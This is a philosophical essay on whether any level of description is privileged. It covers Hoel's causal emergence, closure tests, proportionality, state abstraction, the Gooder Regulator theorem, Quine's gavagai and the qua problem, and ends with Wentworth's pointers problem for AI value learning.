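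Hoel says that moving to a coarser model will "warp" the distribution of interventions, and he treats this as the source of the gain. In a later paper he defends giving each level its own uniform distribution. Someone testing whether a switch controls a light bulb tries "up" and "down" equally often and doesn't weight them by the number of atoms in each position. This is a sensible way to test a switch, but it can't show that switch positions are the right level, because the list of interventions to try comes from the description being tested. Each level therefore gets the score it would have for someone who had already decided to experiment at that level.

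Hoel also considers the objection that the experimenter imposes the emergence on the system. He replies that nature may intervene on a system in regular patterns, some of which may match a coarse description. If so, the surroundings could favour a level without anyone having a goal. But identifying that level would require finding out how the surroundings intervene, and their interventions need not be uniformly distributed.

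The ranking also depends on how finely an observer divides the system into states. Suppose a closer look shows that state 4 consists of three states, and that the system moves among them at random. The fine description now has six states, and its effective information is log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1 bit, the same as that of the two-state description. The system behaves as before, but the coarse level has lost its advantage because an observer recorded one state in more detail.

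### Merging states that act differently

Another objection is that effective information can favour merging states that behave differently, and the merged description can then misdescribe what an intervention does. Merging states 1, 2 and 3 loses nothing because they behave identically.

Suppose a disease affects a stand of ash trees. Each year, a healthy tree has a 60% chance of staying healthy and a 40% chance of becoming infected. An infected tree has a 40% chance of recovering, a 40% chance of staying infected and a 20% chance of dying. Dead trees stay dead. The three-state description has 0.73 bits of effective information. Merging "healthy" and "infected" into "living" gives 0.76 bits, the highest score of any grouping.

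The winning description gives a living tree a 10% chance of dying within a year, because Hoel's method averages the merged states equally. The actual chance is zero for a healthy tree and 20% for an infected one. Someone who plants living trees could therefore lose none of them or about a fifth of them in the first year, depending on whether they are infected, which the description omits. Total cholesterol similarly combines two kinds of particle with different effects on the heart, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind rises.

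Merging healthy and infected trees also distorts predictions over time. Over two years, the merged description predicts that 1 − 0.9² = 19% of living trees die, while following the two groups separately and averaging only at the end gives 18%. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of this research, reports both objections, that some groupings are ambiguous and that the result can depend on whether states or time steps are grouped first. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) attributes the problem to the selection rule, because maximising effective information doesn't penalise a coarse description for departing from the fine dynamics.

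The philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, questions whether effective information measures emergence that exists in the world. According to the survey, he holds that a higher score shows that a coarse description gives a better causal explanation, but not that the coarse level has new causal powers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, found little in a related essay by Hoel that "the world’s most orthodox reductionist would disagree with", since everyone agrees that people need higher-level descriptions to make useful predictions. If Dewhurst is right, the score measures how good an explanation is, which can depend on what the investigator wants explained.

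### The 2025 revision

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, accepts two criticisms of his original theory. It needed the uniform distribution to detect emergence, and it named only one scale, although brains and computers seem to work at several. The new score adds two quantities and subtracts 1:

- Determinism, 1 − H(E | C) / log₂ n, is high when each state has a predictable successor.
- Specificity, H(E) / log₂ n, is high when the successors are spread over many states.

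Here n is the number of states in the description. The total equals EI / log₂ n, which the original theory called effectiveness.

Hoel then moves from the finest description to a coarse one, merging states in small steps, and credits each step with the amount it adds to the score. In the four-state example, the fine description scores 0.41. Merging two of the random states adds 0.17, and merging in the third adds another 0.42. The revised theory therefore spreads the credit over several scales, including the finest, though the two-state description still gets the largest share.

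A system has many such paths, and *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the method to all of them. A description gets credit only for the amount by which it beats every finer description below it. One example has five states: a source, two states that form a cycle, and two sinks where the system ends up. Only 5 of its 52 possible groupings get any credit, and the one that separates source, cycle and sinks gets the most. A single best level is a special case under this method. Jansma and Hoel show how to design systems that have one, including some where only one coarse grouping out of 877 possible groupings contributes.

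Someone who wants a single scale can still take the description with the highest score and the least merging, as Hoel suggests. The revised theory is more plausible as an account of brains and forests because it doesn't require them to have one true scale. That also makes it a weaker objection to the premise that nothing ranks the levels.

Hoel still recommends a uniform distribution at each scale but says that emergence no longer depends on it, which holds in the four-state example. If the experimenter sets state 4 a quarter of the time at both levels, the descriptions still tie at 0.81 bits. The new score divides this by 2 for the four-state description and by 1 for the two-state one, so the coarse description now scores higher, at 0.81 against 0.41.

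Dividing effective information by its maximum for the number of states is a choice too. Hoel compares the old and new measures on a system with eight states in two groups of four. In one case, each state has a 62.5% chance of staying the same and a 12.5% chance of changing to each of the other three in its group. The eight-state description has 1.45 bits of effective information and the two-group description has 1 bit, so the original measure ranks the fine description higher. The new scores are 0.48 and 1, which puts the coarse description first. The fine description conveys more information, but the coarse one is more reliable for its size. An experimenter who has to tell the eight states apart needs the extra bits, and nothing in the system's dynamics makes that goal wrong.

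The revision also does not always check for misleading merges. Hoel discards any coarse description whose predictions differ from the fine one's over the next five steps, which would rule out merging healthy and infected ash trees. Jansma and Hoel drop this check because it made no significant difference to their results. It would matter for the ash trees, where the two-state description ("living" and "dead") scores 0.76 and the three-state one scores 0.46.

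### Closure tests

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, instead ask whether a coarse description is self-contained, as a computer program is. When a program adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on the electrons in the chip.

Let X be the fine process and Z a coarse description of it. Z has informational closure when

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

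where I is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Someone who already knows the history of Z can't predict its future any better by learning the fine details.

To define causal closure, Rosas and colleagues group the histories of X that give the same forecast for Z, then group the histories of Z in the same way. Z is causally closed when the two groupings match, so that Z's own history reflects every distinction in X's history that affects what Z does next. They prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent, but warn that the result supports claims about interventions only if X includes everything relevant.

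Computational closure compares the simplest models that predict X and Z as well as possible. Each model groups together all histories with the same forecast. Z is computationally closed when its model is a coarse-graining of the model for X, so a scientist can derive the coarse theory by simplifying the fine one. If Z depends only on the current state of X, informational closure implies computational closure, but the reverse doesn't hold.

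A simple test is sufficient when a system's next state depends only on its present one. Any two states in the same group must have the same probability of moving into each group. The ash tree grouping fails because it puts healthy and infected trees together, though they have different chances of dying.

A gas in two connected chambers passes this test. At each step, a randomly chosen one of the n molecules moves to the other chamber with probability q. If the left chamber contains z molecules, that number falls by one with probability qz/n, whichever molecules they are. Anyone who wants to predict or control the number can therefore ignore which molecules are in which chamber.

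Several nested levels can pass the test at once. Rosas and colleagues describe a walker on a network of tightly connected communities with weak links between them. The walker's individual location passes, and so does its community. If some communities have 10 locations and others have 20, the size of the walker's current community also passes.

The test can also accept too many levels. Pure noise counts as closed, because fine detail can't help predict something unpredictable, and two exact copies of one process count as two levels. Rosas and colleagues therefore prefer to look for closed groupings in the simplest predictive model, which has already merged states with identical forecasts. In Hoel's four-state example, six of the 15 possible groupings are closed. The simplest model has only two states, so it has only two possible groupings. One is the trivial description that merges everything,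 and the other is the two-state description that Hoel's original measure selects.

### An owl in four trees

The two approaches don't always agree so well. Suppose an owl roosts in one of four trees, an oak and a birch in each of two groves, north and south. Each night it has a 60% chance of staying in the same tree, a 30% chance of moving to the other tree in its grove, and a 5% chance of moving to each tree in the other grove. Seven of the 15 possible groupings of the trees pass the closure test.

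| Description of the owl's position | Number of groups | Effective information | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tree | 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Which grove, and which tree if south | 3 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Which grove, and which tree if north | 3 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Which grove | 2 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Which species | 2 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| North oak or south birch, against the other two | 2 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
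| Somewhere in the four trees | 1 | 0 | undefined |

The grove passes the closure test because the owl has a 90% chance of staying in its grove from either tree. The species passes because an owl in an oak has a 65% chance of being in an oak the next night, whichever grove it starts in. Grove and species cross-cut each other, so the test permits two descriptions of the owl that can't both belong to a single hierarchy of levels. It also permits pairing the north oak with the south birch, which nobody would consider a natural category. Looking for groupings in the simplest predictive model doesn't remove any of the seven, because the forecast is different for each tree.

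The original version of causal emergence chooses the individual tree. Jansma and Hoel's version gives most credit to the individual tree and the grove, a little to the two mixed descriptions, and none to the species. Hoel regards this kind of difference as a reason to go beyond closure, because he thinks a closure test identifies valid descriptions but doesn't show what any of them adds. He is right that "somewhere in the four trees" passes and adds nothing. But the closure test also shows why a low score doesn't make a description wrong. Someone who studies how owls use oaks can predict the species as well as anyone who knows the exact tree, though neither can predict it well.

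### The choices that remain

The closure test doesn't require a distribution of interventions, because its condition on the probabilities applies to every starting state. It therefore depends less on convention than effective information does. It still takes the fine states and the length of a time step as given, and Rosas and colleagues assume that the system's statistics don't change over time.

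The time step can determine the level. If a warden records the owl's tree only once a week, the north oak and the north birch give almost the same forecast. An owl in the north oak has a 30.25% chance of being there a week later and a 30.23% chance of being in the north birch. To a very good approximation, the simplest predictive model then needs only two states, the groves, whereas a warden who checks every night needs four. How often each warden checks probably depends on what they want to know.

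Using the shortest meaningful time step, as a defender might suggest, is natural for an owl that moves once a night, but it yields all seven closed descriptions without ranking them.

If the closed descriptions all use the same distribution of interventions, the finest always has at least as much information as any other, so ranking them by information would always lead the forester to track molecules. Dividing the information by the description's size favors small descriptions, and Hoel's two theories show how much the result depends on this division. A ranking between these extremes needs a penalty for extra detail. An agent's memory, computing power and goals could set that penalty, but neither Hoel's theories nor that of Rosas and colleagues derives one from the system alone.

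These attempts therefore don't refute the premise that nothing in the world ranks the levels, though a better measure might. The closure test gives more support to the shared-set reply, because it excludes descriptions regardless of anyone's goals. It rejects eight of the 15 ways to describe the owl's position, as well as "living" and "dead" for the diseased ash trees. A merchant may prefer to count only living trees, but a record of infections would still improve the forecast of how many will be left to cut.

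## How much detail a given goal or question requires

The closure test left seven valid ways to describe the owl's position but did not rank them. The best one to use depends on the question. An observer needs only today's grove to forecast tomorrow's grove, and only the species of today's tree to forecast whether the owl will be in an oak tomorrow. To forecast whether it will be in the north oak, the observer needs to know whether it is in the north oak, the north birch or either of the two southern trees today, because each of these three groups gives a different chance.

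A sufficient description keeps everything needed to answer a stated question. Let s be a detailed state of the system, D(s) the group in which a description D puts that state, and Q the answer to the question. Then D is sufficient when

P[Q | s] = P[Q | D(s)] for every s

The coarsest sufficient description puts two states in the same group exactly when they give the same probabilities for Q. Merging any two of its groups would make it wrong about at least one of the merged states, and every other sufficient description splits its groups further. A question and a list of possible states therefore together determine exactly one coarsest sufficient level.

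This makes precise the claim that goals determine the level of description, but it doesn't rule out any way of grouping things. Every grouping is the coarsest sufficient description for at least the question of which group a thing belongs to. For example, if a forester numbers the trees on a map, "odd or even" is the coarsest sufficient description for someone who wants to know whether a tree's number is odd.

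The ecologist Richard Levins offered a way to exclude such cases. In *Strategies of abstraction* (2006), he argued that abstractions are not true or false but more or less enlightening for the problem under study, and that an abstraction may be useless if it only helps to answer questions about itself. The numbers on the map fail this test. "Oak" passes, because knowing that a tree is an oak helps to predict its acorns, its insects and when it drops its leaves. Levins thought that scientists need a cluster of abstractions with different scales and starting assumptions, since each may capture a different aspect of a problem.

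### Yablo's pigeon

Philosophers have argued about the right amount of detail mostly in connection with causes. The best-known example comes from Stephen Yablo, and James Woodward retells it in *Proportionality* (2021). A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Did she peck because the target was red or because it was scarlet?

Yablo argues that Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things, pecked at a scarlet target because it was red. He holds that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including everything that made a difference and nothing that didn't. "Scarlet" is too specific because she would also have pecked at a crimson target, and "coloured" is too general because she would have ignored a blue one.

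If we want to explain whether the pigeon Sophie pecks, and the possible states are the colours of the target, the coarsest sufficient description is "red or not red". For a second pigeon that had learned to peck only at scarlet, it would be "scarlet or not scarlet". The level changes, even though the target is the same, because we are explaining a different effect. In a comment under Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Woodward similarly says that proportionality concerns the dependencies relevant to a specified effect, and that this is closely related to choosing a level or grain.

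Yablo also made the stronger claim that the scarlet colour did not cause the peck in this case. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected with a numerical example. Suppose Y depends on X, and Y is 6 when X is either 3 or 22. If X is 3, it seems true that this caused Y to be 6, even though 22 would have had the same effect.

Woodward accepts this objection, so he treats proportionality as a matter of degree. In his version, a causal claim can be false because it describes a dependence that doesn't exist, such as Sophie pecking at targets of any colour, or it can leave out a dependence that exists and should be represented. The claim about scarlet is true, but it omits Sophie's response to other reds, so the claim about red is better.

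It is less clear whether people judge causes this way. Woodward knew of only one relevant set of experiments, by Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng in 2000, which found that similar considerations strongly influence judgments. He had found no study that simply asked people about Sophie.

### Which alternatives to count

*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) argues that proportionality can't explain why high-level explanations are sometimes better. It criticizes Woodward's interventionist theory, on which X causes Y if some ideal manipulation of X would change Y in some circumstances. X can be any variable with at least two possible values.

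She gives the example of a car that crashes on a bend. One explanation uses a variable whose values are "over 30 mph" and "not over 30 mph". Another uses a variable whose only values are exactly 50 mph, at which the car crashes, and exactly 20 mph, at which it doesn't. The second variable satisfies the proportionality principle, as stated, as well as the first does, because each of its values corresponds to a different outcome. The principle therefore gives no reason to prefer the first, higher-level explanation.

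A natural fix is to require the variable to cover every relevant possibility. This rules out the variable with two exact speeds, because the car might have been travelling at 40 mph. But Franklin-Hall argues that it also leads to explanations so general that they are almost empty. If Sophie also pecks when someone offers her food, a variable that covers every possibility must merge food with red targets. We would then have to say that she pecked because something happened that makes her peck. Franklin-Hall concludes that balancing coverage against stability, meaning how well a causal relation holds when background conditions change, doesn't recover the explanations scientists give either.

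Woodward's notion of omission answers part of the objection. The variable with two exact speeds omits the fact that the car would also have crashed at 40 mph, so it does worse than the 30 mph threshold. But a variable that lists every possible speed also omits nothing, even though it is far more detailed than the threshold. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, describe a light bulb for which the position of a dial is a maximally proportional cause, despite some redundancy. They also point out that the criterion counts against lossy compression, in which a coarser model loses a little information about the effect but is simpler. Woodward's criterion therefore excludes descriptions that are too coarse, but excluding those that are too fine requires some other consideration, such as the effort of handling detail.

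Franklin-Hall's deeper point, about which alternatives to count, also applies to the coarsest sufficient description, because that description depends on a list of possible states. It is "red" if the list contains only coloured targets, and something broader if the list also contains food. Woodward's requirement covers only dependencies that should be represented, and which ones should be depends partly on what the investigator is trying to find out.

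Ross, in *Multiple Realizability, a Causal Perspective*, reports that Sober went further and held that the amount of detail in an explanation is a matter of taste. Taste does seem to settle which question a person asks, but not how much detail the answer needs. Someone may be interested in Sophie or in the pigeon that pecks only at scarlet, but "red" is not a sufficient description for the second bird, whatever that person's taste. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, used information theory to measure proportionality and found it irrelevant to whether higher-level causes can be autonomous. They found specificity, roughly how finely a cause controls its effect, much more informative.

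### What a goal requires

An agent with a goal needs a description that lets it act well, which is a different requirement from answering a question. Computer scientists study this with Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward. A state abstraction groups states that the agent will treat as the same.

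*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) orders five kinds of abstraction from finest to coarsest, and *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, summarises the results. The table lists what states must have in common before each kind of abstraction may merge them, and whether an agent using the merged states will still find an optimal policy. Planning means calculating a policy from known probabilities and rewards, and learning means estimating the value of actions by trial and error.

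| What merged states must share | Planning finds an optimal policy | Learning finds an optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and chances of moving into each group | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under an optimal policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the estimates may never settle |
| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

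An abstraction that preserves only the best action in each state can leave out detail needed for planning. Suppose a forester must choose between paths to two stands of timber, one worth 10 and the other worth 1. The best action in either stand is to cut, so the abstraction may merge them. The forester then can't work out which path to take, because both lead to the same merged state. Someone who already had the correct action written down for each place could still choose the right path, because following a plan requires less detail than making one. An abstraction that also preserves the best action's value keeps the two stands separate.

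The same goal can require different levels of detail, depending on what the abstraction must preserve. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, gives the example of a grid in which each state has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. The agent can move towards its destination, or it can advance the colour or the counter, which brings it no closer. The penalty for advancing the colour depends on the colour. All three of the paper's abstractions leave out the counter. To preserve the value of every action, the agent must track its position and the colour. To preserve the best action and its value, it needs only its position. To preserve just the best action, it needs only its horizontal position, but planning with that alone can produce a worse policy.

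Even when an agent only needs to act, a goal may also not have a single coarsest sufficient description. Suppose a forester can thin, spray or replant each of three stands. Thinning and spraying work equally well in the oak stand, spraying and replanting in the ash stand, and thinning and replanting in the birch stand. The forester can group oak with ash and spray both, ash with birch and replant both, or oak with birch and thin both. No treatment suits all three stands, so none of these two-category descriptions can be made coarser. Exact ties like this are rare, but near ties must be common.

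If every tree in a real forest is worth a slightly different amount, a rule that merges only trees of equal value will merge none. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) points out that exact abstraction helps little when no two situations are exactly alike, and studies merging situations that are only similar. The forester then has to decide how large a difference to ignore, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

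### Harwood's board

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood uses a game to argue that goals alone can make agents' concepts differ. The game is simple enough that we can measure how much detail each goal requires. The board is a 6-by-6 grid of black and white squares. A program moves a cursor one square at a time and can flip the colour of the square it is on. After a million steps, the program receives its score. Program A scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. Program B scores a point for each white square on the outer rim and each black square in the central 4-by-4 block.

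If the cursor is equally likely to be on any of the 36 squares, its exact position carries log₂ 36 ≈ 5.17 bits. To decide whether to flip a square, program A needs the square's colour and whether it is in the top or bottom half. The half carries 1 bit of information about position. Program B needs the colour and whether the square is on the rim (20 squares) or in the centre (16 squares), and that distinction carries 0.99 bits. Both programs also need a routine for moving the cursor around the board, but they can use the same one.

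Each half contains 10 rim squares and 8 central squares, so knowing which half a square is in doesn't help program B determine whether it is on the rim. The two programs keep almost the same amount of information, but none of it overlaps. A program with both goals would need to distinguish four regions, which takes 1.99 bits.

Even when a coarse description is sufficient for a goal, the goal alone doesn't make an agent use one. Harwood notes that program A could also get a perfect score with a lookup table that lists what to do in each of the 36 positions, without referring to halves. He expects the concept of a half to appear only if training penalises long programs. The level of description therefore depends on both the goal and the penalty for detail.

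### Goals that arrive late

Harwood's programs have a fixed goal throughout training. In a constructed variation, an agent learns its goal only after it has decided what to remember. It sees which square it is on and writes a note about the position, then loses sight of the board. A referee tosses a fair coin for each region of the board to choose its target colour, then announces the colours. The agent must use its note to say whether its square should be black or white. To be right every time, it must have recorded which half the square is in if the regions are the two halves (1 bit), which row if they are the six rows (2.58 bits), or the exact square if they are the 36 single squares (5.17 bits).

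An agent with a shorter note has to guess the most common colour among the squares that match the note. The table shows how often this guess is right.

| What the note records | Bits | Colours announced by half | By row | By square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 75% | 66% | 57% |
| Half | 1 | 100% | 75% | 59% |
| Row | 2.58 | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Exact square | 5.17 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

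If the agent doesn't know which kind of announcement is coming, it has to record the exact square to be safe. It can work out the row and the half from the square, so keeping nested levels takes no more memory than keeping the finest one. Cross-cutting levels take more memory. If the referee might announce colours by row or by column, the agent needs 5.17 bits to be ready for both, while either announcement alone would require 2.58.

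Wentworth generalises this reasoning in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. That theorem is W. Ross Ashby and Roger Conant's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system, such as a thermostat for a room, must be a model of that system. Wentworth argues that they proved only that an optimal regulator without unnecessary randomness behaves as if it first worked out the system's state and then chose its action. The regulator needn't represent that state internally, and Ashby and Conant's definition of a model includes even a device that simply copies its input. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) also note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that many simulated creatures in artificial life research perform their tasks apparently without a model.

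Wentworth's own version, which others call the Gooder Regulator theorem, has four conditions:

- The agent makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two rounds, and the agent must store what it needs from the earlier one.
- Storage is costly, so the agent keeps as little as it can while still acting optimally.
- The later information can set many different "games", meaning decision problems. For any two different beliefs that the early observation could justify about the system, at least one game must have different best strategies under the two beliefs.

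Let X be the early observation, S the state of the system that matters to the games, and M what the agent stores. Wentworth shows that M must contain exactly the agent's probabilities for S given X:

M ↔ P[S | X]

The arrow means that each determines the other. If two observations lead to the same probabilities, the agent should play every game the same way after either, so storing the difference would waste memory. If they lead to different probabilities, some game requires different strategies, so an agent that stored them identically would sometimes play badly. In the variation on Harwood's game, if two squares in different rows get the same note, the referee may announce different colours for those rows, and the agent will then be wrong about one of the squares.

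A few possible goals can force an agent to keep every detail. Six carefully chosen colourings of the board are enough to distinguish all 36 squares, because six black-or-white answers can distinguish up to 64. An agent that knows it will be asked about one of these six colourings, but not which one, must still store the full 5.17 bits to be sure of answering correctly.

This supports Wentworth's suggestion that an agent benefits from having many abstractions if it will learn its goals only later. An estate manager whose contracts change every year has more reason than the timber merchant to record species, age and disease. But the theorem takes S as given. If every game depends only on the row, the agent has no reason to store the column. How many levels the agent keeps therefore depends on the range of goals it might face, which the theorem doesn't determine.

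The argument also applies only to information that the agent can't get again. Most trees will still be there next year, so the manager can wait for a contract and then inspect them. The manager has to record in advance only what will have disappeared by then, such as how fast each tree grew during a drought.

An agent that accepts occasional mistakes can save a lot of memory. Suppose the referee announces colours by row nine times out of ten and by square otherwise. Remembering only the row gives the right answer about 97% of the time and takes half the memory of remembering the exact square. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* describes a more cautious approach, which keeps any feature of a state that was relevant to at least one earlier task. Walsh and colleagues warn that even this may omit something important if the agent has practised on few tasks or the new one is unusual.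 *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* develops abstractions with guarantees that hold over a distribution of tasks, which suits an agent that knows roughly which goals are likely.

### What people keep in mind in a maze

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022) tested whether people adjust the detail they represent to suit a goal. In a series of online experiments, participants moved a dot through mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had fixed, cross-shaped walls and seven obstacles of four squares each. The start, goal and obstacles changed from one maze to the next.

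Their theory is that people plan with only some of the obstacles in mind. If c is the set of obstacles a person represents, its value is

value(c) = U(plan made using c) − number of obstacles in c

where U is how well the plan works in the real maze, with all seven obstacles present. Each step to the goal costs 1 and so does each obstacle represented, so it is worth representing an obstacle if doing so saves more than one step. The theory gives each obstacle a probability that a person will represent it.

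In the first experiment, 161 people each navigated twelve mazes and, after each one, rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. Ho and colleagues rescaled these eight-point ratings to run from 0 to 1. Ratings were higher for the obstacles that the theory predicted people would represent, by about 0.13 for each standard deviation in its predictions. The result held in a second experiment with 162 people, in which the obstacles disappeared after the first step, so participants had to plan the whole route in advance.

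Ho and colleagues designed four mazes in which some obstacles were important for choosing the route but far from it, because people might remember an obstacle simply for being close to the route. After completing a maze, each of 78 people saw two obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. The theory predicted both their accuracy and confidence. In another version, participants saw an obstacle only while they held the mouse pointer over it, and the theory predicted which obstacles they looked at and for how long.

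Two control groups provide the most useful evidence about goals. One group of 88 people saw patterns identical to the mazes for as long as the original participants had spent planning, but their task was to press a key when a red dot appeared. The other group, of 80 people, followed breadcrumbs along the original participants' routes, so they made the same moves without planning. These groups' answers did not fully account for the planners' answers, which suggests that people remembered obstacles for reasons beyond what they saw or where they moved. When the analysis included the control groups' answers, the theory's coefficient for accuracy fell only from 0.65 to 0.58, though its coefficient for confidence fell from 0.104 to 0.039.

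Ho and colleagues also compared their theory with ten other explanations, including each obstacle's distance from the route and the possibility that people notice obstacles as a side effect of searching through possible moves. For each of their nine measures, the theory was one of the two best single predictors.

The comparison with the red dot task is close to the test the argument about goals needs, because both groups saw the same patterns and only their tasks differed. The planners remembered details that mattered for planning, which is good evidence that goals influence which details people represent. But the experimenters had already divided each maze into seven separate obstacles, so participants only had to choose among parts that were easy to see, which fits the shared-set reply. The maze experiments didn't test whether people draw boundaries that nothing marks, as Harwood's game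 requires a program to do.

The experiments also don't show how people decide what to ignore. To find the best set of obstacles, Ho and colleagues' program plans a route for each of the 128 possible sets and tests it in the full maze. That is far more work than planning once with all seven obstacles, so people must have some easier way to choose. Ho and colleagues leave finding it to future research.

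## Pointing at one concept among nested candidates

Two people can have the same concepts and still misunderstand each other. Suppose a forester points at an oak and tells a new assistant, "Look after that." She is also pointing at some leaves, a member of a species, a tree, several tonnes of timber and part of a wood. The assistant has all of these concepts, but if she means the oak and he thinks she means the wood, he may fell the oak to give younger trees more light.

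The shared-set reply explains how the assistant can have the concept the forester has in mind. He still has to work out which concept she means, and her gesture fits all the candidates.

### Quine's rabbit

The best-known version of this problem comes from Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist visits a community whose language is unrelated to any that outsiders know. A rabbit runs past, and a local says "gavagai". After more sightings and questions, the linguist is confident that people will agree to "gavagai" whenever a rabbit is in view. But an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life are in view at the same times. More pointing doesn't help, because nobody can point at a rabbit without also pointing at the other two.

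The linguist could touch the rabbit's ear, then its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. Quine answered that the linguist must first translate the local word for "same". If that word might mean "belongs with", a yes would fit rabbit parts as well as rabbits.

According to *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013), Quine accepted that a practical linguist will choose "rabbit", following an unstated maxim that short words usually refer to lasting, fairly uniform objects that move as a whole against their background. But he insisted that the choice has no objective basis.

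Someone who believes in natural abstractions can defend part of the maxim. The parts of a rabbit move together, so the position of one helps to predict the positions of the others. A rabbit's ear and the patch of grass behind it have no such connection. The linguist therefore has a reason to prefer "rabbit" to "ear and grass", but much less reason to prefer "rabbit" to "undetached rabbit part". One is present exactly when the other is, so the presence of either gives the same information, and the two differ only when somebody counts them.

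"Rabbit" and "animal" are easier to separate, because a passing fox is an animal and not a rabbit.

### The qua problem

On the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, a word gets its reference when somebody in contact with a thing names it, and other speakers then pick the word up. Nobody needs a correct description of the thing. A traveller can name the platypus while believing that it isn't a mammal, and the word will still refer to platypuses.

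Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny pointed out that any sample belongs to many kinds. An echidna, for example, is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate. The qua problem, named after the Latin for "as", is the question of what makes a name given to an echidna apply to it as an echidna and not as a mammal.

Papic (2024) explains in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved* that the difficulty arises at several points. Contact with a cat doesn't determine whether the speaker is naming an individual or a property. It also doesn't determine which individual (the cat, the cat without its hair, or the cat during the past minute) or which property (being a cat, being a mammal, or being orange).

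Devitt and Sterelny adopted a hybrid theory, in which the speaker must also have some description in mind. If she intends to name a species of animal, she isn't naming a colour or a texture. The description doesn't have to identify the species on its own, since her contact with the animal also helps determine what the name refers to.

This has two problems. First, if kangaroos turned out to be angels, a speaker who had intended to name a species of animal would have named nothing, although many people think she would have named kangaroos. Second, the speaker must already be able to refer to animal species, but children usually learn "dog" before "animal".

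Max Deutsch thinks no description is necessary. If hot acid cracks a glass beaker, the beaker cracks because of the heat, not the acidity. In the same way, Deutsch argues, when a man called Adam sees an elephant and names it, he does so because it is an elephant, not because it is loud.

Papic replies that causes usually have many relevant properties. The beaker also cracked because of its shape and the thickness of its glass. Adam wouldn't have spoken if the elephant had been microscopic or on the other side of the world, but "elephant" doesn't mean "large thing near Adam". His intentions matter too, since if he had already decided to call the next animal he saw an "elephant", he would have called a mouse one. Papic is right that a naming has too many causes for causation alone to single out one kind.

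Another defence of the causal theory adds a rule for choosing among the properties. Marion Godman, Antonella Mallozzi and David Papineau call a property super-explanatory if it explains why a kind's other common properties occur together, as water's molecular structure does. The name could then attach to whichever property explains the most of what the speaker perceived. Being a cat explains the whiskers, the hunting and the shape of the face, while being a mammal explains fewer of these. To name animals in general, a speaker would have to look at several kinds of animal.

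This rule chooses a level, but it tends to choose a narrow one. Being a Dalmatian explains everything about a particular dog that being a dog explains, and also explains its spots. So someone who points at that dog to name a concept would pick out Dalmatians rather than dogs, unless the rule lets them ignore the spots. In that case, we also have to choose how much the speaker may leave unexplained.

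### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth describes a related difficulty for AI systems that are supposed to act on a person's values. He observes that people mostly value things they infer rather than observe directly, such as trees and the happiness of strangers. These are latent variables in the person's model of the world. The pointers problem is to find which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to them, and to say what "correspond" means.

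Sometimes nothing in the world corresponds to a person's concept. For example, a person may value the happiness of ghosts. Wentworth thinks that "tree" does correspond to something, because trees are a pattern that recurs in many places. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice that examining one tree reveals something about others.

A system trying to help a person may predict badly if it uses that person's model of the world. But a more accurate model may not include the things the person values.

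Wentworth gives the example of a system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low if its pictures include news photographs of mass graves. The system may learn that the person wants to avoid mass killings, or only that the person wants to avoid news of them. Showing more pictures won't help the system distinguish the two, because a killing that nobody reports won't be in the pictures. This resembles Quine's rabbit, except that the two readings would lead to very different actions.

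One commenter expected a capable system to know what people mean by ordinary words. Wentworth answered that the designers also need the system to do what they mean, so their program or training signal has to point at the right thing. Another commenter doubted that the system would understand the words as people do. Its concept of a fusion power generator might include only what makes fusion efficient, while a person's concept includes safety, so they would be using the same words at different levels of detail.

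Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, argued that researchers shouldn't impose a general method of matching one model to another. How to carry a person's value into a new model depends on what that person would endorse, and people have practice at this because they often revise their ideas of what exists. Wentworth thought a general method probably exists, as long as it reports an error when nothing matches.

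### What people learned from the microscope

People have kept the concept of a tree through at least one large change to their model of trees. In Wentworth's example, they discovered that wood consists of cells and went on calling the same plants trees.

This is good evidence that a concept can keep referring to the same things while beliefs about their parts change. The causal theory predicts this, since the word was attached to the plants, not to a description of their insides. The evidence also suggests that an AI system with a far more detailed model of trees could still use the concept that people use.

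But "oak", "tree", "plant" and "wood" all kept their reference after microscopes came into use, so the episode can't show which of these levels somebody meant by pointing.

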